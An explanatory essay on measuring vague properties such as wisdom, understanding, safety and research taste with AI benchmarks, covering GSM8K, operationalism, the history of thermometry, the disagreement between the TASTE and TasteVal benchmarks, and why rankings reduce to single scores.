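# Measuring a vague property with a single benchmark score

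## What a benchmark is, and what makes a property hard to pin down

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The rule turns each system's responses into a number, and researchers rank the systems by that number. Some benchmarks cover a narrow skill such as transcribing speech, but many newer ones are named after a broad quality such as reasoning, understanding or safety. People who develop, buy or regulate AI often treat the scores as summaries of what a system can do and how safe it is. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), these summaries influence which systems people adopt and which research they pursue.

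Benchmarking is older than modern AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to the purchase of computers. In the early 1960s, buyers could consult published reports on how different machines performed on the same prototype tasks, so they didn't have to weigh every feature of every machine. In the 1980s, researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted a similar arrangement for speech recognition and machine translation, in which competitors worked from the same public training data and submitted their programs to a referee for scoring. These were practical, narrow jobs, so the main thing to check was whether the test resembled the job. Raji and colleagues object that researchers later used the same format to measure properties as vague as "language understanding".

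### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for large language models. The paper divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure (here called the property), the task, the metric and the claim that people make from the result. There is often another step, aggregation, between the metric and the claim. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021).

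GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, in a person or a machine, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks differ from rulers and scales in this respect. Researchers therefore need a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the property. Choosing the tasks and scoring rules that will produce this proxy is called operationalisation.

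Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. GSM8K has about 8,500 items, with about 1,000 set aside for testing and the rest released for training. In one training item, quoted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. To find how many she sold altogether, the solver has to halve 48 and add the result to 48, which gives 72. All the problems take between two and eight such steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. Contractors wrote the problems, and other contractors solved them to check the answers. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 per cent contain an error serious enough to break the problem.

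A metric is the rule that turns responses into a number. GSM8K uses exact match: a final answer of 72 earns the point for Natalia's clips, and any other answer earns nothing, however good the working. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on a marker's opinion, but, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge, it also gives credit to solutions that reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, because arithmetic slips were a common source of error and were not what they wanted to study. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* left the models to do the arithmetic themselves. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable, although both carry the name GSM8K. Bean and colleagues suggest handling the arithmetic within the benchmark, for instance by letting a system answer with an expression such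 as 48 + 48/2, which the scoring program then evaluates.

Aggregation is the rule that combines sub-scores, meaning the scores for separate components, tasks or criteria, into one score or ranking. GSM8K needs little aggregation because every item counts equally and the score is the share of test problems that the system solves. Equal weighting is still a choice, because it makes a two-step problem add as much to the score as an eight-step one. If two systems each solve 80 per cent of the problems, they get the same score even if one fails only on the longest problems and the other fails occasionally on problems of every length. Separate sub-scores for short and long problems would show the difference. A list of uncombined sub-scores is called a profile, and the sub-scores need weights only if someone wants to combine them into a single score.

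The last part is the claim that the score is used to support. Bean, Hafner and colleagues give an everyday example in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*. Players of LinkedIn's puzzle games receive messages saying they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs", based on how fast they finished. The finishing time may be accurate, but the step from a fast time to "smarter" needs an argument. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are more cautious when readers extend the result to logical reasoning in general. Cobbe and colleagues themselves attribute the problems' difficulty partly to interpreting the question correctly, so a low score could reflect poor reading as well as poor reasoning. The degree to which a score supports claims about the property it is meant to measure is called construct validity.

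### Four ways to be nebulous

The property GSM8K measures is somewhere in the middle of the range from easy to hard to define. Reading handwritten digits is at the easy end, and Bean and colleagues use it as their example of the well-defined targets that AI evaluation used to have. The writer of each digit meant one of ten symbols, and a system either names that symbol or does not, so people agree on what it means to read a digit correctly. A hurried 4 may still pass for a 9, and a system's score on digits written by office workers may predict little about its score on children's digits, but these are problems with particular images and with sampling.

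Wisdom, understanding and safety are at the other end, and they are hard to pin down for several reasons that are worth keeping apart.

Some properties have no sharp boundary. There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, and reasonable people will disagree about whether 180 centimetres is enough. This kind of vagueness causes the least trouble for a benchmark, because a score can express a degree without anyone choosing a cutoff. But someone has to choose one when the decision is yes or no, such as whether a system is good enough to release.

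Other properties have several components. Physical fitness, for example, includes strength and stamina. A weightlifter and a marathon runner are both fit, and further measurement won't show who is fitter until someone decides how much strength and stamina each count. A benchmark designer can measure the components separately, but has to weight them to combine them into a single score.

People may also dispute what counts as having the property. The philosopher W. B. Gallie, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), compared two disagreements about a painting. If one person says it is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean, and examining the paint will settle the matter. If the question is whether it is a work of art, they may know everything about the picture and still disagree, because the dispute is about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie called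 a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves such disputes.

Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles to show how such a dispute could arise without anyone being confused. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are whichever side plays best. Good bowling involves speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, and each team specialises. One relies on speed, for example. Each team's supporters call it the true champions, and they could agree about every ball bowled and still disagree about the title. One objection is that the teams are playing different games under one name, fast bowling and straight bowling, so using two words would end the quarrel. Gallie argued that the contest is genuine if all the teams derive their style from the same admired exemplar and disagree about which features of its play mattered most.

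The objection has some force for AI, where one word often covers several things, but the pattern is still recognisable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Gallie's account to "intelligence" and recalls the 2023 argument over a research team's report of "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. People on both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. More test items would not have helped, so a benchmark designer in that position has to choose a definition and state it.

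Finally, a property may depend on context and values. A dose of medicine that is safe for an adult can be dangerous for an infant, and a laboratory cannot measure how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. Choosing a benchmark's items fixes one context, and choosing which answers to mark as right fixes one set of values.

These four features overlap. For example, Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept include that it is internally complex, persistently vague and expresses approval. But a property can have one of these features without the others. Height has no components, for instance, but the boundary of "tall" is blurred. Each of the three examples has a different mix of the features.

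### Wisdom, understanding and safety

Wisdom has all four features. It comes in degrees and has many components. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares seven psychological accounts of wisdom, which differ on what those components are. The Wise Reasoning Model lists habits of thought, namely intellectual humility, seeking out other viewpoints, integrating them, and flexibility. Balance Theory requires that a person use knowledge for the common good and with positive ethical values. A political fixer might be humble about the limits of his knowledge, see every side of a question and use all this to enrich himself. He would do well on the first account and badly on the second. No further information about him would resolve the difference, because the dispute is about what counts as wisdom.

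The disagreement also appears in data. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, report that different measures of wisdom tend to correlate at no more than about 0.30, which means that one measure accounts for at most about 9 per cent of the variation in another. Depending on the measure, studies have found that wisdom rises with age, falls with age, does neither, or follows a curve in either direction. There is no outside criterion of who is wise against which to check the measures.

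Researchers also disagree about how deep the dispute goes. Glück and Weststrate think the rival models mostly describe different parts of one thing, as in the Indian story their title refers to, where blind men each touch one part of an elephant and give incompatible descriptions of it. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* also calls the models compatible. Yet when a group of researchers offered a common model as the consensus of experts, *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* criticised them for not reviewing the models already in print. Even if all the components fit into one scheme, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each of them.

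Wisdom also depends on context. Johnson and colleagues describe a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague. This is wise because the colleague knows more about the patient's history, but deferring to a different colleague could be foolish. Glück and Weststrate add that people who reason wisely in a psychologist's laboratory may not act wisely under stress.

Understanding is hard to pin down mainly because researchers dispute what it requires. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) notes that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. It cites a 2022 survey of 480 language-technology researchers, in which 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent did not. One camp pointed to what the models could do. The other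 held that understanding requires concepts tied to experience, and that a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having been tickled. Better performance does not answer this objection, which concerns the model's lack of experience. Although systems have improved enormously since 2022, *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) still describes what benchmark results reveal about a model's cognition as highly disputed.

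Keller and Eisenmann also think that part of the dispute comes from a mistake about boundaries. Critics see a model fail a task that people can do, and conclude that it lacks the capacity altogether. That follows only if the capacity is all or nothing, but evidence from humans suggests a continuum. Understanding also has several components, including prediction, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and explaining oneself to others. Of the four things that make a property hard to pin down, dependence on values applies least here. People's hopes or fears about AI may affect how they use the word "understanding", but whether someone understands a sentence does not obviously depend on anyone's moral views.

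For safety, by contrast, context and values come first. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, and may be judged less safe for that reason, since it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. The same ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor could also help a poisoner. A system's safety therefore depends partly on who is using it and for what, which a test of the system alone leaves out.

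Safety engineers break risk down into at least two components, the likelihood of a harmful event and its severity, and commonly multiply them. By that rule, a 1 in 100 chance of a harm rated 1 is equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm rated 100, because both come to 0.01. Many people would not accept that the two are equally safe, even if their arithmetic is correct. The boundary between safe and unsafe is also blurred. In practice, engineers set a target probability of dangerous failure at a level that society will accept, and call a system safe enough if it stays below that target. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a property whose definition is contested. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which reviews about 100 publications critical of benchmarking, reports ethical concerns over what evaluators should measure and by whose standards.

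Despite these difficulties, researchers have built benchmarks for such properties and reported the results as a single number. Why must the results be reduced to one number, when a profile of sub-scores would keep more of the information? And when can we take that number as evidence of the property it is named after?

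## Turning a concept into a test, with wisdom as the example

Before a test can produce a score, someone has to decide what it will ask and which answers will earn credit. This is called operationalisation, and for a property as disputed as wisdom it takes a series of decisions, each of which could have been made differently. *Measurement Validity* (2001), by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, describes four levels in this process: the everyday concept, an explicit definition, indicators and scores. In 2025 Hanna Wallach and colleagues recommended a version of this scheme for evaluating generative AI.

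### From an everyday word to a score

The everyday concept is all the different things people mean by a word. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. She draws on her life experience to show them why they should compromise now and put their relationship first in the long run. Most people would call this wise, but some would be thinking of her experience, others of her concern for both children, and others of the quality of the advice.

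An explicit definition keeps some of these meanings and drops the rest. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as the ability to deal successfully with intractable problems, which can't be solved by calculation because, for example, the probabilities can't be worked out or the values at stake have no common measure. Willa meets this definition, and so does a general who wins an unjust war against the odds, because it requires success but not good aims. A contented hermit who avoids such problems gives no evidence of whether he meets it, although many people would call him wise.

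Indicators are the observations that a researcher will accept as evidence. In Willa's case, one indicator is whether her children are still on speaking terms five years later. This is close to what the definition describes, but it takes five years to observe and depends partly on luck. A researcher is more likely to ask people what advice they would give and look for signs of wisdom, such as admitting how little they know about the family. That takes a few minutes, but it is evidence about how people talk.

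A rule then converts each answer into a score. A rater might give it 1 to 5 points for humility, or a program might count phrases such as "I might be wrong".

A mistake at one level carries through to the next. Perfect agreement among ten raters on how humble an answer sounds doesn't make humble-sounding advice any more likely to be wise. Adcock and Collier therefore have researchers work both up and down the levels. When someone widely considered unwise gets a top score, the researcher can change the scoring rule, look for a better indicator or reconsider the definition.

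### Whether a test can define its own concept

A researcher could try to avoid the argument about definitions by saying that wisdom is whatever the wisdom test measures. The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something similar for physics in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). The view became known as operationalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces it partly to his laboratory work. Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and at those pressures every known gauge broke down. Until he devised a new way to measure the pressure, he couldn't say how high it was, and it was hard to see what a claim about it would mean.

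Bridgman drew a similar lesson from Einstein. Physicists could not say whether two distant events happened at the same time until they specified a way to check, such as sending light from each event to the midpoint between them. Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For example, people measure a goal post with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light there and back. On Bridgman's view, these are strictly two concepts of length. Physicists may use the same name for both as a convenience, provided that the two methods agree wherever both can be used.

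Some psychologists adopted the idea because it gave them something publicly observable to work with. Edward Tolman, for example, treated hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding, which other laboratories could reproduce. If we applied the idea to wisdom, the humble but self-serving political fixer from the previous section would be wise on one test and unwise on another, and there would be no further question of whether he was wise.

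The drawback is that if every test has its own concept, findings from one wisdom questionnaire can neither support nor contradict findings from another, and changing a single item creates a new concept of wisdom. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end, whereas science aims for a simple and unified account of what we observe. Bridgman allowed that two methods might measure the same thing, but he wanted someone to demonstrate it first. That demand is reasonable even for people who reject his theory of meaning.

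Another philosopher, Donald Gillies, objected that if a test defines the concept, the test is automatically valid. If a confidence trickster got the top mark on a wisdom questionnaire, he would by definition be the wisest person who took it, and nobody could cite him as evidence against the questionnaire. But researchers do reject bad tests, so they must mean something by "wisdom" beyond the score. Bridgman later admitted that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

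A weaker version of Bridgman's idea survives. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, later psychologists used operational definitions to state which observations they would provisionally accept as evidence of a property, while leaving open the possibility of a better test. Bridgman's attention to detail is also worth keeping. He asked whether someone measuring a moving street car should jump on from behind or let it pick him up in front, because any such detail might change the result. Similarly, letting a model use a calculator on GSM8K might change its score.

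### How temperature and the thermometer improved each other

If a concept means more than its test, researchers need something to check the test against, and it isn't obvious what to use when nobody can observe the property directly. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes this difficulty as circular, because testing a theory about a quantity requires a reliable way to measure it, and judging whether the measurement is reliable requires a theory of the quantity.

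Early users of thermometers faced the same circular problem. Fluids expand when heated, but not all at the same rate. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points may disagree in between. In the same bath of water, for example, the mercury one might read 50 and the alcohol one 44. To find out which is right, you would need to know the true temperature, which is what the thermometers are supposed to measure. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard.

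The philosopher Hasok Chang gives a more hopeful account, which Tal summarises. People started with touch, which put objects into a rough order from cold to hot. Thermoscopes, which showed warming and cooling without a numerical scale, agreed with touch often enough that people came to trust them somewhat, and could then use them to correct touch. A deep cellar, for instance, feels warm in winter and cool in summer although its temperature hardly changes. Thermometers with scales let scientists test their theories more precisely, and better theories helped them build better thermometers. Scientists also chose the fluid partly on evidence, settling on air in the mid-nineteenth century after detailed experiments on how reproducible the readings were with different fluids.

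Wisdom may be harder to measure than temperature was. Researchers have a rough starting point in other people's judgments. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) checked several measures partly against whether other people had nominated the respondent as wise. But two nominators may have different ideas of wisdom, whereas almost anyone who touches an ice cube and a hot cup will agree on which is hotter. It is also unclear what later work could refine. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give different numbers but rank baths of water in the same order. Measures of wisdom correlate at no more than about 0.30, as Glück and Weststrate reported, so they rank people very differently.

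Wisdom also lacks well-tested laws. Scientists can detect a bad thermometer when its readings conflict with laws that hold everywhere else. Psychologists have not settled whether wisdom rises or falls with age, so researchers cannot fault a measure of wisdom for getting that trend wrong.

Values are another obstacle. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being and quality of life can develop the way physical measurement did, and cites Anna Alexandrova's argument that ethical considerations bear on whether such a questionnaire measures the right thing. This applies at least as strongly to wisdom. No experiment can show whether the political fixer should count as wise, whereas experiments gave scientists a reason to prefer air to alcohol in thermometers. Tal also cites Leah McClimans, who argues that questionnaires should not always be uniform, because researchers sometimes need open-ended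 questions to learn anything relevant from people. This problem doesn't arise in thermometry, where the object being measured doesn't have to interpret a question.

### Four ways of measuring wisdom

Psychologists have measured wisdom anyway. Glück and colleagues note that the established measures are based on quite different definitions, so a researcher's choice of measure may strongly influence the results. One way to see the differences is to ask how an unwise person could score well on each measure.

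The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm treats wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. Respondents discuss a dilemma in someone's life, and raters score their answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of strategies for dealing with it, attention to context, allowance for differing values, and handling of uncertainty. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* used a dilemma about a friend's unrealisable dream. Two raters scored every answer on all five criteria, and the researchers averaged each answer's ten ratings. The averages ranged from 1.80 to 5.10.

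This method rewards well-informed advice that looks at a problem from several sides. An advice columnist who keeps making serious, avoidable mistakes in her own life could score very well, because she knows what good advice sounds like. The score also depends on what the raters can recognise. The same researchers had answers rated on Chinese criteria of wisdom, but the student raters did not agree well enough on one of them, "spirituality of disengagement". The researchers thought the students had probably not understood it, so they brought in a 35-year-old psychology professor and a 33-year-old editor, who agreed closely.

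Self-report questionnaires are much cheaper, because respondents rate themselves. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale treats wisdom as a set of personality traits covering curiosity about life, reflection and compassion. The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) has 24 statements, and respondents mark how far they agree with each on a five-point scale. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, which used the SD-WISE in a study of a mental-health app, quotes statements including "I am good at perceiving how others are feeling" and "I have trouble making decisions". The total score is the sum of the answers, and agreeing with the second statement lowers it.

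Such scales give higher scores to people who think well of themselves. A rash man may never have regretted anything, make decisions easily and sincerely believe that he reads other people perfectly. If each answer earns between 1 and 5 points, he can score the maximum of 120. A woman may judge people far better than he does, partly because she has noticed how often she gets them wrong. If she gives herself 3 or 4 points throughout, she scores about 84. Her humility, which several theories count as part of wisdom, has lowered her score by about 36 points.

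It is hard to know how common this is. Some wise people may see their strengths as clearly as their limits, and would rate themselves accurately. But the questionnaire alone can't distinguish an accurate high rating from a vain one. Checking the answers for consistency doesn't help much, since the rash man's answers are consistent. The problem also affects studies of whether people have become wiser. For example, the Serene app teaches self-compassion, which could raise people's SD-WISE scores by leading them to judge themselves more kindly, without making them any better at advising Willa's children.

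**Rated reflections.** Igor Grossmann, a psychologist and one of Johnson's co-authors, has presented respondents with a social conflict and asked how it might develop or how they would resolve it. Raters then score the reflections on criteria fixed in advance. Grossmann's Wise Reasoning Model consists of habits of thought and, unlike the Berlin paradigm, doesn't list knowledge of life as a component. Willa might therefore lose points for telling her children firmly what to do, even if long experience had taught her that she was right. Someone who sees everybody's point of view and observes that circumstances may change could score well without ever reaching a decision.

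**Word lists.** Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025), in *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, replaced the raters with a program. They showed 100 people in India, aged 10 to 39, thirteen stick-figure drawings of dilemmas, such as finding an unclaimed wallet, and recorded them thinking aloud. The program searches the transcripts for phrases from five lists, one for each component of wisdom. "I think" counts towards reflectiveness, for example, "call the police" towards prosocial orientation, and "maybe I am not sure" towards intellectual humility. The score for a component is

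matching words ÷ total words.

A 40-word answer with 4 words from the humility list scores 0.1. If the answer is cut to 10 words and keeps those 4, it scores 0.4, so packing stock phrases into a short answer raises the score. An answer like "I think I'd keep the wallet" gets credit for reflectiveness, but careful reasoning about who might have lost it gets none unless it contains a listed phrase.

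The program then rates each component low, moderate or high and combines the ratings using 21 rules. One rule gives a high wisdom rating to a person who is high in humility, perspective-taking and reflectiveness. Under the published thresholds, however, an answer begins to count as high on one of these only when about two thirds of its words match the list for that component. No sensible answer could do that for one list, let alone all three, unless the program rescales the shares in a way the formula omits. The program rated 90 participants low, 10 moderate and none high. Kaman and colleagues attribute this partly to their deliberately demanding standard and partly to the participants' youth, but the difficulty of reaching the thresholds may be a simpler explanation.

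The paper's title refers to Z-numbers, which pair a score with a degree of confidence in it. For the degree of confidence, Kaman and colleagues used each participant's answer, on a scale from 1 to 10, to the question "How wise was your decision?" But that answer rates the decision's wisdom rather than the participant's confidence, and a person can be quite certain of having made a poor decision.

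### How far the measures agree

Kaman and colleagues compared their wisdom scores with two self-report scales. The rank correlation was 0.22 with SD-WISE and 0.20 with the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, and the margin of error for the second included zero. They describe the relations as modest and offer them as a consistency check on a proof of concept. They also write in their abstract that the scores had negligible relations with unrelated traits, but the strongest correlation they report was with extraversion, at minus 0.31, meaning that outgoing people tended to get lower wisdom scores. Perhaps outgoing people talk more, so stock phrases make up a smaller share of what they say, but that would need testing.

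The established measures correlate only slightly more strongly with one another. At a correlation of 0.30, about 60 per cent of the people in the top half on one measure of wisdom would also be in the top half on the other, if the scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution. Chance alone would put 50 per cent there. A school that used one test to choose the wisest half of its pupils would replace about two in five of them if it switched to the other.

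Two measures of wisdom may correlate weakly even if both are sound, for example because one captures knowledge of life and the other captures humility. But then "wisdom score" is a misleading name for either one alone, and by Bridgman's standard the two should not yet share a name.

### A test for wise machines

Johnson and colleagues also want to test AI systems for wisdom, and they see three obstacles. First, a model may have memorised the standard tests and discussions of good answers, so an impressive response may not reflect fresh reasoning. Second, wisdom concerns how one chooses a course of action, so the test has to examine the reasoning as well as the outcome. Third, the wise choice depends on details, as with the cardiologist who consults a junior colleague, and a three-sentence dilemma leaves most of them out.

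They consider two ways of testing similarly complex abilities. Researchers have given models collections of psychological tests, but these mostly check final answers and supply little context. The philosopher Paul Thagard instead asked GPT-4, an early model, to explain a range of unfamiliar topics, and he himself judged the explanations comparable to the work of a thoughtful graduate student. An expert can assess reasoning this way, but one person's impressions are of little use for comparing many models or tracking their progress.

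Johnson and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by adapting Grossmann's method. Researchers would present AI systems with social conflicts like those used in tests of people, along with new variants that could not have been in any system's training data, all described in enough detail to give the necessary context. Raters would use fixed criteria to score the systems' reflections. AI systems could eventually do the rating if their scores agreed well enough. The test would also include problems that an AI system might face when acting for itself.

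New scenarios should reduce memorisation, and longer descriptions should help with context, but the reasoning process is harder to assess. A written reflection is still an output, and it may not describe the reasoning that produced the decision. Elsewhere in their paper, Johnson and colleagues describe one view that people can observe and report their own reasoning, and another that people see only what they decided and infer a plausible reason afterwards. The researchers thought the AI systems of 2024 seemed to work in the second way. If so, raters would be scoring the quality of an explanation inferred after the decision.

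Choosing the raters raises the earlier disputes again. Johnson and colleagues suggest using people who score highly on measures of wisdom, but the choice of measure would then determine who is on the panel. Selecting by SD-WISE, for example, could fill it with people who think well of themselves. Johnson and colleagues also warn that no test can replace watching how AI systems behave in the world, so they recommend introducing the systems slowly.

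Even a perfect version of this test might not capture what people mean when they call a machine unwise. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. The complaint is largely that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A system could write a thoughtful reflection on a family quarrel and still have that fault.

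### One name, two tests of "research taste"

"Research taste" is researchers' term for good judgement about which problems to pursue and which experiments to run. It matters for forecasts of AI progress because a system with good taste could direct research as well as carry it out. Two benchmarks published in 2026 seem to give opposite results on whether AI has it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. It also limits how often any one proposal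 can appear. After both restrictions, 92 pairs remained.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen label 77 per cent of the time on these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other leading models' scores from guessing. Small differences between scores mean little, because someone tossing a coin for all 92 pairs would usually land between about 40 and 60 per cent.

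*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a result much more favorable to models. Each model is given one of eight AI research problems and tries to get the best result it can. It describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports back. The model then designs the next experiment, continuing for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, using the same coding agent, and the best attempt served as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model reached it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but cautions that its score might involve some leakage and that the benchmark may be more about experimental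 design.

Models do worse than human researchers on one test of research taste and better on the other. If both tests measured the same property, at least one would have to be badly wrong. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

The tests set quite different tasks. In TASTE, a model chooses once between two written plans that nobody carries out. TasteVal gives the model a problem and lets it try something, see the result and try again. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure this. A researcher who chose pointless questions could still do very well on TasteVal by getting excellent results on the problems it set.

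They also use different standards for success. TASTE rewards agreement with experts, so a model that recognised merits the experts had underrated in a proposal would lose the point. A reader commenting on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong worked out that the experts had spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

TasteVal measures how well the finished work performs, to avoid relying on opinion. But this restricts it to problems with quick and clear feedback, which many questions in AI safety lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

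Even within TasteVal, the measured rate of progress depends on the metric. The best models have doubled their taste about every three months since December 2025 if taste is measured by how little computing they need. If it is measured by the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models and experiments are the same in both cases. The first figure measures speed and the second measures quality, but either could be reported in a headline as progress in research taste.

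Other benchmarks have turned the phrase into still other tasks. *TastyBench* used the rate at which a paper gathers citations as its proxy for a good project, although its creators suspected that the proxy was flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the research literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what researchers published in 2026. This rewards predicting what a field will do, which may not be the same as knowing what it should do. For example, a brilliant idea that everybody overlooked would score badly. *IdeaTaste* offers some evidence that this problem was uncommon. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing their source, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst.

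The shared name can mislead people who use the results. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which research taste helps determine how fast AI improves. This moved the median date for superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They call this a naive extrapolation and note that their figures are upper bounds if the ability to choose problems improves more slowly than the abilities they measured.

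Readers may drop such qualifications. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe the TasteVal trend as growth in AI's ability "to self-direct research", although the models did not choose any of the problems in TasteVal. Their own benchmark, SnyderBench, separates choosing a question from designing a study. It compares AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

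## Why a benchmark ends in one number

TASTE and TasteVal each give a model one figure at the end, and the SD-WISE gives each respondent one total. There is an argument that this is unavoidable for anyone who wants to rank the systems or people they test. It has three premises:

1. For any two systems, the results must show that one has more of the property than the other, or that they tie.
2. These verdicts must be transitive, which means that if A has at least as much of the property as B, and B has at least as much as C, then A has at least as much as C.
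3. If the verdicts on a finite set of systems meet both conditions, someone can give each system a number so that more of the property always means a higher number and a tie means equal numbers.

If all three premises are true, a benchmark that ranks every system is equivalent to a score, even if its designers never publish one. The third premise is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the other two.

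### From a ranking to a score

The proof of the theorem produces the numbers by giving each system one point for every system it beats. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B and C tie and each beats D. Then A, B, C and D score 3, 1, 1 and 0, which reproduces the ranking.

Giving each system one point for every rival it beats produces scores that match the ranking for any finite list. If one system beats another, transitivity means that it also beats everything the loser beats. It also gets a point for beating the loser, so its score is higher. Two systems that tie beat exactly the same rivals and get the same score. These are the only cases, because under the first premise any two systems either tie or one beats the other.

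The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many things to rank, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose someone ranks systems by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties, and both qualities can take any value from 0 to 1. The scores at each level of safety would span a stretch of the number line, from the least helpful system to the most helpful. No two stretches could overlap, because a safer system outranks every less safe one. Each stretch would contain at least one fraction, so every level of safety would need a fraction of its own. But there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores can't all fit on the number line.

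This doesn't rule out a single score in practice, because real benchmarks have finitely many possible results. If safety and helpfulness are whole-number marks out of 100, the formula 101 × safety + helpfulness gives exactly the ranking that Debreu's rule requires, in which no amount of helpfulness makes up for a lower safety mark. A system with 81 for safety and 0 for helpfulness gets 8,181, while a system with 80 for safety and 100 for helpfulness gets 8,180.

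The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose three systems score 60, 57 and 54, and any difference below 4 points could be chance. If "no clear difference" counts as a tie, the first system ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that physical comparisons have the same problem, because they reveal only approximate equality, which is not transitive. Researchers usually treat such cases as uncertainty about the true order, which assumes that there is one. Some ways of combining sub-scores produce a worse failure, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings shows how hard such cycles are to avoid without giving up some other desirable property.

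### Order, differences and ratios

The scores 3, 1, 1 and 0 show only the order. The scores 100, 40, 40 and 7 would give the same ranking, so nobody can infer from either set how far ahead A is.

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much someone can change the numbers without losing information. The numbers on a nominal scale, such as those on football shirts, are only labels, and any others will do if different players still have different numbers. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order loses no information. For example, the Mohs scale ranks mineral hardness from 1 to 10 according to which minerals scratch which, and the step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 8 to 9.

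An interval scale also represents the size of differences. Celsius is one, and people can convert it to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. But its zero is arbitrary, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a true zero, and the only free choice is the unit. Six kilograms is twice three kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

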